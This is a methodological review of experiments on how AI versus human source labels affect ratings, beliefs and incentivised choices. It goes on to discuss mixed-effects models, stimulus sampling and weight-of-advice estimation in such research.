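Experiments with source labels mostly record one of four outcomes: a rating of an item or its source, a stated preference for one source over another, a change in the participant's own belief, or a choice that has consequences.

Suppose some patients read an AI's advice to have a mole removed, and others read the same advice under a doctor's name. The first group might give colder ratings and say they would rather have asked a doctor, yet still believe the mole is dangerous and be just as likely to book the operation. A researcher who collected only ratings would then report algorithm aversion, and one who counted only bookings would report no difference.

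Ratings and stated preferences can differ from behaviour for several reasons. A question about the adviser draws attention to the label, while someone deciding what to believe can also consider the advice itself. In Antoniou's equation, beliefs about the source count for less when the content is a clear signal of quality. Preferences are also relative. Someone who thinks that doctors are right 90% of the time and an AI 88% will always prefer the doctor, but has reason to follow either one almost equally if only one is available. Money can also outweigh a mild dislike that people can express in a rating without losing anything.

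Chance can produce the same pattern. If a label significantly lowers ratings but has no significant effect on beliefs, the two effects may still be the same size, with the effect on beliefs measured less precisely. To show that they differ, researchers have to compare the two effects directly, or estimate the effect on beliefs precisely enough to establish that it is close to zero.

### Persuasion under three labels

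Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured changes in belief. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Few people have firm views on these policies, which included letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that the author was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author.

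The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no clear difference:

| Comparison | Difference in support after reading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label, without people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

Disbelief in the labels can't explain the result, because 95% of the people who saw the AI label and 89% of those who saw the human label believed it. Excluding the disbelievers makes the estimate larger, but it removes 74 people who saw the human label and only 29 who saw the AI label. Removing more sceptical readers from one group than the other can itself create a difference.

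The experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. At the edge of the interval, the AI label would lower support by 2.89 points compared with the human label, about 30% of the average persuasive effect. Compared with no label, it could plausibly remove at most about 18% of that effect. The comparison with no label is the relevant one for a law that requires labels on AI-written text, because human-written text would stay unlabelled. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points (p = 0.044 after correcting for tests of several characteristics).

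The labels in this experiment also had no significant effect on ratings of the messages' accuracy or on people's willingness to share them, so the experiment does not show that labels change ratings without changing beliefs. The British news experiment is a better example of this, because its label lowered confidence in the article's accuracy but left support for basic income almost unchanged.

The two experiments may have produced different results on accuracy because their labels were worded differently. One label credited an expert AI model, and the other was a disclaimer at the end of what looked like a BBC report. The style of the messages may matter too. Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements, and they suspect that a logical, factual message is credible whoever wrote it. They expect a larger penalty for AI-written messages that imitate a personal,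 human style, but did not test this.

### Equal persuasion, unequal approval

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, tested whether the same people's ratings and beliefs respond differently to AI advice. Participants read about a difficult legal case, either a prisoner's request for parole or a defendant's plea of insanity, and marked their support for granting it on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", marked their support again, and rated how much they approved of the adviser giving that advice.

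In Study 1, each of 196 people judged both cases with the same type of adviser. In the parole case, arguments in favour raised support by 5.1 points and arguments against lowered it by 8.9. In the insanity case, they raised it by 8.8 points and lowered it by 7.3. In Study 2, 211 people each judged one case and heard from both advisers, who argued for opposite sides. The arguments again changed people's views. The type of adviser did not significantly affect the size of the change in either study.

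Approval followed a different pattern:

| Average approval (0–100) | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, parole | 62.0 | 54.1 |
| Study 1, insanity plea | 59.0 | 49.1 |
| Study 2, parole | 62.1 | 50.6 |
| Study 2, insanity plea | 68.7 | 45.4 |

The human adviser received more approval in all four comparisons, though the first gap narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). In Study 2, which also measured trust on a scale from 0 to 5, people trusted the AI's competence and reliability slightly less than the human's (3.14 against 3.47) and its integrity and benevolence much less (2.54 against 3.48). When Aydin and Malle adjusted for this moral trust, the gap in approval disappeared. People may therefore have disapproved of an AI taking part in a moral decision rather than of the quality of its argument.

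The evidence for equal persuasion is weaker than the evidence for unequal approval. In Study 1, support for parole differed by 14 points between people who read an argument for it and people who read one against it, after adjusting for their initial views. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference between the two advisers' effects, so the AI could have been only about half as persuasive as the human. For the insanity plea, the margin was about 9 points on an effect of 16. However, Bayesian analyses favoured no difference over a difference in all four tests, by factors of about 2 to 6.

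Aydin and Malle also found almost no correlation between approving of an adviser and moving towards its argument. They conclude that people process the content of advice and evaluate its source separately. However, the approval question referred to "this particular advice". Someone who already wanted to grant parole would probably approve of an argument for it and have little room to move, while someone who initially opposed it might move a long way and approve only moderately. That could hide a link between approval and persuasion.

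### Preferring an adviser and using its advice

In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) compared people's stated preferences for advice with their use of it in two studies of geopolitical forecasting. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they said they preferred a combination of human and algorithmic advice on both subjects.

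None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. A survey of the same people would have found aversion on one subject and appreciation on the other, although neither affected their forecasts.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) reports a partial exception. In two experiments, 138 and 578 people played an investment game for money. In each round, they chose an investment, saw advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. The first experiment had 32 rounds and the second had 26. Before playing, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human).

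In the first experiment, the average preference was 56.8, slightly in favour of humans. The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ significantly between the AI and the human. But people with a strong preference gave more weight to the adviser they preferred. The second experiment replicated all of these results.

The averages can't support Musso and Kappes's conclusion that preferences "barely matter". The average preference of 56.8 is close to indifference at 50, so even if preferences completely determined how people used advice, the effects of favouring humans and favouring AI would mostly cancel out, leaving a small average difference between the advisers. The link between preference and behaviour among people with strong preferences is more informative, and suggests that a strong enough preference can predict behaviour.

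In the second experiment, people's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their use of it better than their stated preference between the two sources did. This makes sense because each participant received advice from only one source and never had to compare advice from both.

Differences in what studies measure may also explain why they disagree about the effect of feedback. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that when people forecast from several facts about a case, as in the 2015 experiments, they prefer algorithms before they receive feedback and prefer human judgement afterwards. Studies in which people extend a series of past values report the opposite. The first kind of study usually asked which forecast people preferred, while the second measured how they used advice, so the reversal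 might come from the outcome measured rather than the forecasting task.

### Hypothetical questions and real judgements

*A Simple Explanation Reconciles "Algorithm Aversion" and "Algorithm Appreciation"*, a 2024 working paper by Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund, attributes much of the conflict between findings of aversion and appreciation to the difference between hypothetical questions and real judgements. Logg also co-wrote the 2019 paper on algorithm appreciation. As Sunstein and Gaffe summarise the evidence, people in a variety of scenarios use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgements than when they respond to hypothetical questions.

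The proposal fits much of the literature on aversion in the broad sense. The medical studies by Longoni and colleagues asked people to imagine needing care, while Logg and colleagues had people estimate a man's weight and then showed them advice. The proposal fits aversion in the strict sense less well, because participants in the 2015 experiments made real forecasts for money and still abandoned the model after seeing it err.

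*Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) used both ratings and choices as outcomes across five experiments. In the first three, participants imagined that a fund manager or a computer algorithm could decide which companies to exclude from a fund, and rated how acceptable this was. Study 3 also covered decisions about which companies to invest in more heavily. In the last two experiments, participants chose between knowledgeable people and a neural network to predict share prices.

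| Study | Participants | Outcome | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 466 | Acceptability, 1–5 | 2.95 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1,231 | Acceptability, 1–5 | 3.45 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 683 | Acceptability, 1–5 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 705 | Choice, with a bonus for picking the more accurate adviser | 48% | 52% |
| 5 | 743 | Choice, after reading that both had performed similarly | 57% | 43% |

The ratings show clear aversion (d from −0.25 to −0.81), and the choice with a bonus shows none. But the questions differed in subject as well as realism. A person can consistently think that an algorithm predicts prices well and that it should not decide which industries are too immoral for a pension fund. Niszczota and Kaszás themselves warn that the two kinds of study differ in nature.

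Studies 4 and 5 are more alike, yet the preference for humans returned in Study 5. Participants in Study 4 may have expected the algorithm to be more accurate and so had a financial reason to choose it. Participants in Study 5 had no such reason, because they knew the two performed about equally. This pattern fits the idea that many people mildly prefer a human but give up that preference for better performance. However, the bonus and the information changed together, so the effect of payment remains unclear.

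The investment studies by Schaap and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of real stakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average choice was 0.34 points closer to the algorithm when people had a real £1 to invest than when they imagined investing their income (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.65). This is weak support for Logg and Schlund, because the two studies recruited separate samples instead of randomly assigning people to the real or imagined version.

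A proper test would give everyone the same task and labels and randomly decide whose answers have real consequences. It would also have to separate two meanings of "hypothetical". Participants may be unpaid, or they may imagine an adviser from a description instead of reading actual advice. Unpaid participants who read real advice can still judge its content, so paying them might change little.

### Choices with money at stake

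In a laboratory experiment at the University of Mannheim, 102 students repeatedly chose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. The manager in each session was the participant who had scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. In each of ten rounds, the manager and the algorithm made six investments, choosing each time between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The students saw every decision and result, and could then switch. Their earnings came from one randomly drawn round.

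At equal fees, 56% initially chose the algorithm (95% confidence interval 46% to 66%). The share fell to 44% in the fourth and fifth rounds, then rose to 63% in the last two as the algorithm's lead grew. The algorithm earned €0.58 more than the manager per round on average.

The researchers also asked students what they would choose at other fees, and the students knew that one of these choices would count. When the human cost €1 more than the algorithm, 13% initially chose the human. When the algorithm cost €1 more, 15% chose the algorithm. Few students were therefore willing to pay €1 extra for either type of manager, but the fee steps were too coarse to detect a preference worth a few cents.

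Everyone saw the algorithm make mistakes, so the experiment also provides evidence about aversion in the strict sense. Students did not punish the algorithm for bad results significantly more than they rewarded it for good ones. But the estimated reaction to bad results was 20% to 60% larger, and a sample of about 100 is too small to rule out a difference of that size. The temporary drop to 44% could be a short-lived version of the 2015 effect or noise.

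A companion survey of German adults makes the contrast between hypothetical and real choices less clear. Among the 596 respondents who had heard of investment algorithms, 48% said they would entrust an imaginary €20,000 to an algorithm rather than a human manager. Among those aged 18 to 24, the figure was 60%, close to the 56% of students who chose the algorithm for real money. But only 7% of the 596 said they invested through an automated adviser, compared with 22% who said they used a human fund manager. Habit, existing accounts and the range of products on sale affect real investments, so a paid laboratory choice does not directly measure market behaviour either.

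Other incentivised evidence points towards aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) had people divide up an investment themselves or delegate it to an automated adviser that always made the choice with the highest expected payment. Many chose for themselves and earned less as a result. According to the working-paper version, people used the adviser in only about 40% of cases even when deciding for someone else.

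Unlike the Mannheim students, these participants could invest for themselves, so those who refused to delegate may have been overconfident or wanted control. Showing that the algorithm was the problem would require a comparison with a human adviser.

Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that when a decision carried a risk of loss, people became less willing to use an algorithm that outperformed a human expert. Paying participants gives them a reason to think about accuracy, but the risk of losing something may make them more anxious about handing over control.

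### How far people follow AI advice on a pension

Researchers can also use choices to measure how much of a recommendation people adopt. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 investment products. Participants then saw an AI-recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Each participant received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won based on a computer simulation of their retirement wealth, so riskier portfolios made the bonus less predictable.

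The researchers randomly assigned people to see either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation from an AI. They scored each final portfolio on a scale with the cautious recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. If everyone had copied the AI, the two groups' average scores would have differed by 1, and if everyone had ignored it, by about 0. The actual difference was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). Adding a short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect.

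After seeing the AI's recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the AI's portfolio, on average by about half of the suggested change. A yes-or-no measure of acceptance would miss most of this. It would also misclassify some people, because 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both higher returns and lower risk than the AI's, although this was true of only 3%. People with this belief revised their portfolios as much as others did, but less of their revision was in the AI's direction.

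Everyone received AI advice, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of labelling the source, and Choi and colleagues say that it is not a direct test of algorithm aversion. A human financial adviser might have changed people's choices more, less or by the same amount. The procedure may also explain some of the change, since participants saw the AI's percentages beside their own and had to enter a new set. Still, the result shows that employees will let an AI change how much risk they take when real money is at stake, which a survey about trust in AI could not establish.

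### When ratings are what matters

Ratings are still useful because other people's approval is sometimes the outcome that matters. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that a government agency that adopts an algorithm may face public resistance even if the algorithm is accurate. If a court used the AI adviser from Aydin and Malle's experiment, the adviser's arguments might be as persuasive as a lawyer's, but its presence might make the court seem less legitimate. A study that measured only persuasion would miss this loss of legitimacy.

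Reputation is a similar case. Humans & AI, a research group at the Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports an experiment in which 402 people judged a scientist who had delegated parts of a research project to a PhD student or a language model. They considered delegating to the model less acceptable than delegating to the student (d = −0.78) and were less willing to trust future projects to a scientist who had delegated to the model (d = −0.80). These effects are nearly four times the average effect in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis.

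These ratings measure reputation fairly directly, because a reputation consists of what other people think. But participants rated an imagined scientist, and judging a stranger in a survey is easier than withdrawing funding from a colleague. They also expected the model's work to be less accurate and of lower quality (d = −0.85), so the loss of trust may come from doubts about the results as well as disapproval of the method.

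Ratings are a less direct guide to purchases. Someone who slightly prefers human-written novels might always buy one when prices are equal but switch to an AI-written one to save a small amount, much as the Mannheim students switched when fees differed by €1. With a small rating penalty, a seller could therefore lose many customers or almost none, depending on the alternatives. Behaviour is not always more favourable to algorithms than ratings are, and the meta-analyses differ on which shows more aversion. In the field study by Castelo and colleagues, the advertisement for a human's dating advice drew about four times as many clicks as the one for an algorithm's. A company deciding how to advertise such a service would learn more from those clicks than from asking people to rate the advice.

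## Mixed-effects models and the sampling of stimuli

Researchers measure any outcome on particular texts, pictures or questions. Suppose 400 people each read two articles, one labelled as written by a person and the other as written by an AI, with the labels swapped for half of the readers. With 800 ratings, the researchers can estimate the label's effect on these two articles fairly precisely. But an editor deciding whether to label a whole website wants to know the effect on articles in general, and the researchers have sampled only two.

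The label might lower ratings of an obituary but not of a weather report. If both test articles happen to resemble the obituary, the researchers will overestimate the label's general effect. Recruiting another 4,000 readers will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Clark (1973) made an influential version of this argument about language research in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. An experimenter who compares reactions to two lists of words usually wants to learn about the language, but the standard analysis supports conclusions only about the words on the lists. A factor is fixed if the study includes every level the researcher wants to know about, as with the two labels, and random if its levels are a sample from a larger set, as with participants. Clark argued that words are a random factor too.

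Treating stimuli as fixed can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, the standard tests found a significant effect at least ten times as often as they should have. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complained that social psychologists still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account, despite repeated warnings.

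The problem can also persist across replications that reuse the same stimuli. For years, psychologists studied the "risky shift", a supposed tendency to favour more risk after group discussion. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all of those studies used the same set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. The paper recommends using new but comparable stimuli even in a direct replication. Logg and colleagues used the same photograph of one man in more than one experiment, so those results support each other less than they would have with different photographs. Their experiments on songs and dating are better evidence that the finding generalises.

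### What each term absorbs

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates average effects together with how they vary across participants and stimuli. For participant i and stimulus j, the model is:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × label + (p₀ᵢ + p₁ᵢ × label) + (s₀ⱼ + s₁ⱼ × label) + error

The label counts as +½ for AI and −½ for human, so b₁ is the difference between the two in rating points.

| Term | What it absorbs |
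|---|---|
| Intercept (b₀) | The average rating across both labels |
| Label effect (b₁) | The average change in rating when the label names an AI instead of a person |
| Participant intercept (p₀ᵢ) | Some people give everything high ratings |
| Participant slope (p₁ᵢ) | Some people react more strongly to the AI label than others |
| Stimulus intercept (s₀ⱼ) | Some texts score higher than others under either label |
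| Stimulus slope (s₁ⱼ) | The AI label changes the ratings of some texts more than others |
| Error | Everything else, such as a lapse of attention |

The intercepts and slopes with an i or j are the random effects. The model treats each kind as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates how widely they spread. If the stimulus slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, the label effect on about two-thirds of texts lies within 0.2 points of the average.

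The error term usually also includes personal taste. If one reader loves a poem that others find dull, neither the reader's usual generosity nor the poem's overall quality explains the rating. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, cite a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between judges accounted for 15% of the variance, differences between faces for 26%, and particular judges' tastes for particular faces for 33%. An experiment that collects only one rating from each reader for each text can't separate these tastes from random noise.

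A mixed-effects model does not by itself solve Clark's problem. Researchers often fit one that groups ratings by participant but leaves out the stimulus terms. Judd and colleagues warn that this ignores the variation between stimuli, just as the older analyses did.

### How the number of stimuli limits precision

In a counterbalanced design, each participant sees half of the stimuli under each label, and other participants see them with the labels swapped. With N participants and J stimuli, the variance of the estimated label effect is:

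variance = (participant slope variance / N) + (stimulus slope variance / J) + (4 × error variance / NJ)

Participant and stimulus intercepts don't appear in the formula because a generous reader or a good text raises the average under both labels equally. The 4 comes from giving each label only half of the NJ ratings and from subtracting one average from the other, which adds their variances. Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula, but they code the labels as +1 and −1, which makes their slope variances a quarter as large.

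Suppose N is 400, and the standard deviations are 0.3 for participant slopes, 0.2 for stimulus slopes and 0.8 for error. With two stimuli:

variance = 0.09/400 + 0.04/2 + (4 × 0.64)/800 = 0.000225 + 0.02 + 0.0032 = 0.0234

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.153. The stimulus term accounts for 85% of the variance. Omitting stimulus slopes from the model removes that term and lowers the standard error to 0.059, so an estimated effect of 0.2 points looks highly significant (0.2/0.059 = 3.4). With the correct standard error, the ratio is only 1.3.

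Even that overstates the evidence, because the usual cut-off of 1.96 assumes that the researcher knows how much the label effect varies between texts. A researcher who calculated one effect for each text would have to estimate that variation from two effects, which raises the cut-off to 12.7.

These are the standard errors for other numbers of stimuli, with the same standard deviations:

| Stimuli | 400 participants | 4,000 participants | 400 participants, without stimulus slopes |
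|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| 40 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

Going from 2 stimuli to 4 improves precision far more than going from 400 participants to 4,000. With two stimuli, the standard error cannot fall below 0.141, however many people take part. If the true effect were 0.2, a researcher would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it, even with infinitely many participants. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets.

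Using more stimuli doesn't make it safe to leave out their slopes. With 40 stimuli, the standard error from a model without those slopes is still only about half the correct one. If the label had no effect on average, a researcher using that standard error would find a significant effect about 30% of the time with 40 stimuli and about 45% of the time with 2, instead of the intended 5%.

### Label effects measured on one or two texts

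The British news experiment estimated that an AI label lowered confidence in an article's accuracy by 0.163 points, with a standard error of about 0.036. This estimate is for one page about basic income, in a balanced and a one-sided version. If label effects vary between articles with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for articles in general would be √(0.036² + 0.2²), or about 0.20. The 95% interval would then run from −0.56 to 0.24, instead of −0.23 to −0.09.

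The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and an experiment on one article can't test it. As a rough guide, effects within the same publication had a standard deviation of about 0.37 in Cohen's d in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis. Those experiments often differed in task and outcome as well as in text, so the variation between articles alone is probably smaller.

In small experiments, the choice of texts adds less to the uncertainty. Todasco and Cesare used two short stories, and their 95% interval for the label effect ran from about −0.64 to 0.24. Allowing for the same variation between stories widens it only to about −0.72 to 0.32, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few readers.

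When each participant sees only one label, differences in how generously people rate in general no longer cancel out, and the formula gains a term of 4 × participant intercept variance / N. Adding participants can make this term as small as necessary.

Comparisons of actual sources depend more on which texts are sampled than comparisons of labels do. Each text was written by either a person or an AI, so it can't appear in both conditions, and differences in quality between texts don't cancel out. These differences add 4 × stimulus intercept variance / J to the variance of the estimated effect, where J is the total number of texts. In the poetry experiment, readers who saw no labels rated five AI poems 1.12 points above five human poems. If the average ratings of poems from the same source have a standard deviation of 0.5, this term alone gives a standard error of √(4 × 0.25/10), or 0.32.

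A gap of 1.12 is still hard to attribute to chance, but the estimate is much less certain than one would expect with 696 participants. By the same calculation, the 100 texts in the breakup experiment give a standard error of 0.10 for the comparison between human and AI advice. So how the researchers selected those texts is a bigger concern than how many they used.

### Weight of advice when the advice is close

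Another problem in experiments on numerical advice is that the weight of advice is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because its formula divides by the distance between them. If final answers vary by about 2 units, the weight varies by about 0.05 when the advice is 40 units away, and by about 1 when it is 2 units away.

A single extreme score can then distort an average. Among 100 answers, one person who moves 30 units after advice that was 1 unit away raises the average weight by 0.3, about twice the label effect in most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues. Researchers therefore discard or change some of the scores, but they do so in different ways:

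- *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) treats undefined weights as missing (0.67% of the total) and resets weights outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end (2.67%).
- *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) drops cases in which the final answer falls outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, about 3% of 792.
- *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* (2025) removes weights above 1.3 or below −1.3, then pulls the remaining outliers in to three standard deviations from the average.

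These rules affected only a few per cent of answers, so they probably changed the averages little once the extreme scores were gone. But the missing answers aren't a random selection. When the advice is the correct answer, as it was in *Vigilant conservatism*, the weight is undefined if the participant was right the first time, so dropping undefined weights removes people who didn't need advice.

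Truncation, which resets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, keeps every defined answer but introduces a bias. Suppose people would move 40% of the way towards an algorithm's advice and 20% of the way towards a person's, and their final answers also vary randomly, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units. When the advice is 40 units away, almost every score falls between 0 and 1, so truncation barely changes the averages. When the advice is 2 units away, many scores fall outside that range. The truncated averages are then 0.46 for the algorithm and 0.39 for the person, so truncation reduces a true gap of 0.20 to about 0.075.

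Truncation therefore tends to hide a label effect rather than create one, as long as the advice is about equally far from participants' initial estimates under both labels, so it is unlikely to explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation. But it could hide strong aversion, because someone who deliberately moves away from an algorithm's advice gets the same score of 0 as someone who ignores it.

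The distance between advice and a person's first estimate affects how much they use the advice, as well as how noisily researchers measure that use. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. When the advice was close, they were much more likely to leave their estimate unchanged. They also became more confident in it, so a weight of 0 does not always mean that the advice had no influence. Two experiments with the same labels could produce different average weights because the advice in one was closer to people's first estimates.

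### Estimating the weight by regression

Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose to estimate the weight without dividing by the distance. They model the final estimate directly:

final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × first estimate + error

Here w has the same meaning as before, but random variation in the final answer goes into the error term instead of inflating a ratio. Subtracting the first estimate from both sides gives:

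final estimate − first estimate = w × (advice − first estimate) + error

The weight, w, is now the slope of the line relating how far people moved from their first estimate to how far the advice was from that estimate. If the advice equals the first estimate, the answer gives no information about w, but nothing is undefined, so the researcher can keep the answer in the data.

If w is the same for everyone, ordinary regression estimates it as an average of the individual ratios, weighted by the square of the distance to the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, derive this result and compare the regression with truncated ratios. If a participant moves 16 units towards advice 40 units away and 4 units towards advice 2 units away, the ratios are 0.4 and 2. Their plain average is 1.2, or 0.7 if the ratio of 2 is truncated to 1. The regression gives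 (40 × 16 + 2 × 4) / (40² + 2²) = 648/1,604, or about 0.40, because the second answer, which contains almost no information about w, barely affects the estimate.

Rebholz and colleagues also let w vary, as ratings do in the earlier model:

w = average weight + participant's deviation + item's deviation + effect of the source label

The weight people give advice varies by person and by question, and the label can also raise or lower it. Researchers can add other predictors, such as expertise, and test whether the label effect depends on them.

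Rebholz and colleagues applied this approach to Logg and colleagues' Experiment 4, which compared online participants with national security professionals. Laypeople gave the algorithm's advice more weight than human advice. The experts gave all advice less weight than laypeople did and did not distinguish between the sources. The finding of algorithm appreciation among laypeople therefore doesn't depend on calculating ratios and truncating them.

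The reanalysis uses the original answers, so it is not a replication, and it is still limited to 70 experts and four questions. Failing to find a difference among so few experts doesn't show that they treat the sources alike. The equation allows people to follow advice more on some questions than on others, but it gives the label the same effect on every question. If appreciation is stronger for guessing a man's weight than for forecasting sanctions, leaving out that variation makes the standard error too small, just as it does with ratings. Four questions, however, are hardly enough to estimate that variation.

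In a regression, the influence of a piece of advice rises with the square of its distance, so one piece 100 units away counts as much as 100 pieces 10 units away. If people discount very distant advice, a single estimate of w will describe how they treat extreme advice rather than typical advice. Researchers can address this by adding distance as a predictor of w. They also need to put questions on a common scale before pooling them, since an error of 5 pounds isn't comparable to an error of 5 percentage points.

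The method can handle several advisers at once, whereas a single ratio can't divide a person's movement between them. In an online forecasting game, Liu and Sinchaisri gave 69 people advice from two AI systems, one presented as the organisation's and the other as the participant's own. In the regression, each system had some weight, and the participant's first forecast had about a third.

Neither method shows what individuals do on each question. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes Soll and Larrick's objection that an average weight of 0.3 may conceal a mixture of strategies. Everyone might move 30% of the way toward the advice, or 30% of people might adopt it completely while the rest ignore it. These patterns have different implications for anyone deploying an algorithm, and a bell curve describes the individual weights badly in the second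 case. A histogram of the weights would reveal the second pattern.

### Models that fail and variances of zero

Software fits a mixed-effects model by searching for the values that best match the data. If the model has too many terms for the data, it may fail to converge, meaning that the search never settles on an answer. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), for example, the researchers modelled how far participants' production decisions were from an algorithm's advice. They wanted to estimate the level at which this distance would flatten out, but had to use a simpler model because of convergence problems.

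Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every random effect that the design allows. If the model doesn't converge, they suggest dropping complicated interactions that are unlikely to exist. Stimulus slopes are a poor candidate for removal in an experiment on source labels. In the example with 400 participants, removing participant slopes would barely change the standard error, while removing stimulus slopes would cut it by more than half. A researcher who drops whichever term lets the model converge could unknowingly reintroduce the original error.

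Sometimes the model converges but estimates a variance as zero or nearly zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment on AI advice, analysed 3,840 yes-or-no outcomes. The standard deviation in log-odds was 0.0004 between participants and 0.929 between items, so the outcome depended far more on the item than on the participant. If the chance of a "yes" was 50% for an average item, it was about 72% for an item one standard deviation above the average and 28% for an item one standard deviation below. The researchers kept the participant term because they had preregistered it, and found that removing it left every estimated effect the same to four decimal places.

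An estimate of zero variation between stimuli does not establish that the stimuli are alike. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), participants judged whether a human or a model had written each poem. The fitted mixed-effects model estimated that they answered "human" for 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's, with an odds ratio of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.71). The estimated variation between participants and between poems was effectively zero. Participants may have been guessing, in which case their answers would not depend on the poem. But with a modest number of poems, the estimate can also be zero when the poems do differ, and the confidence interval would then be too narrow.

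How precisely an experiment can estimate the variance of label effects across stimuli depends mainly on the number of stimuli, and adding participants can't make up for having few stimuli. Suppose the label effects have an observed standard deviation of 0.2 across stimuli, and the experiment has enough participants to measure each effect almost perfectly. With 40 stimuli, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.16 to 0.26. With 5, it runs from 0.12 to 0.57, and with 2, from 0.09 to more than 6. The model for an experiment with two texts can include stimulus slopes, but the data provide almost no information about their variance.

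### Choosing stimuli or modelling them

Too few stimuli can also make it unclear what an experiment has tested. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) point out that using one stimulus per category threatens construct validity, the match between what researchers vary and the idea they want to study. If one human-written story scores higher than one AI-written story, readers may have responded to the plot, the length or the ending instead of anything typical of human writing.

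In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) argue that researchers should choose stimuli mainly to ensure that an effect occurs for the reason they propose, not to estimate how large it would be for stimuli they didn't use. A companion article, *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025), describes five to ten well-chosen stimuli as more than enough in many situations. On this view, how researchers choose the stimuli and whether the results are consistent across them matter more than how they calculate the average.

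One of Simonsohn's examples is a study of whether people think it is more acceptable to reveal someone's secret when the wrongdoing was intentional. It used 20 pairs of stories and found a clear difference on average, but only 11 pairs showed a significant difference on their own. The largest difference came from a pair in which a man cut himself, either deliberately because of emotional pain or accidentally while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get him help, which has nothing to do with punishing wrongdoing. A mixed-effects model would include this pair in the average without revealing the problem.

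An average effect near zero can also hide effects for individual stimuli. In a study of how people choose partners for a task, participants chose Black partners 23% of the time in one kind of pose and 22% in the other, and the researchers concluded that pose made no difference for them. But pose had a significant effect for about half of those partners individually. Participants chose one of them 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one.

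Simonsohn and colleagues propose "Mix-and-Match" for choosing stimuli and "stimulus plots" for analysing the results. In Mix-and-Match, researchers divide the possible stimuli into categories and sample from each in a way that others can reproduce. A stimulus plot shows the effect for each stimulus next to the range expected by chance if all the true effects were equal. In a labelling experiment, such a plot could show whether a small average penalty comes from every text or only a few.

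The usual model can miss that difference. Suppose an AI label lowers ratings by 1 point for a tenth of texts and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is −0.1 and the standard deviation across texts is 0.3. Someone who assumed a bell curve with these values would wrongly conclude that the label raises ratings for about 37% of texts.

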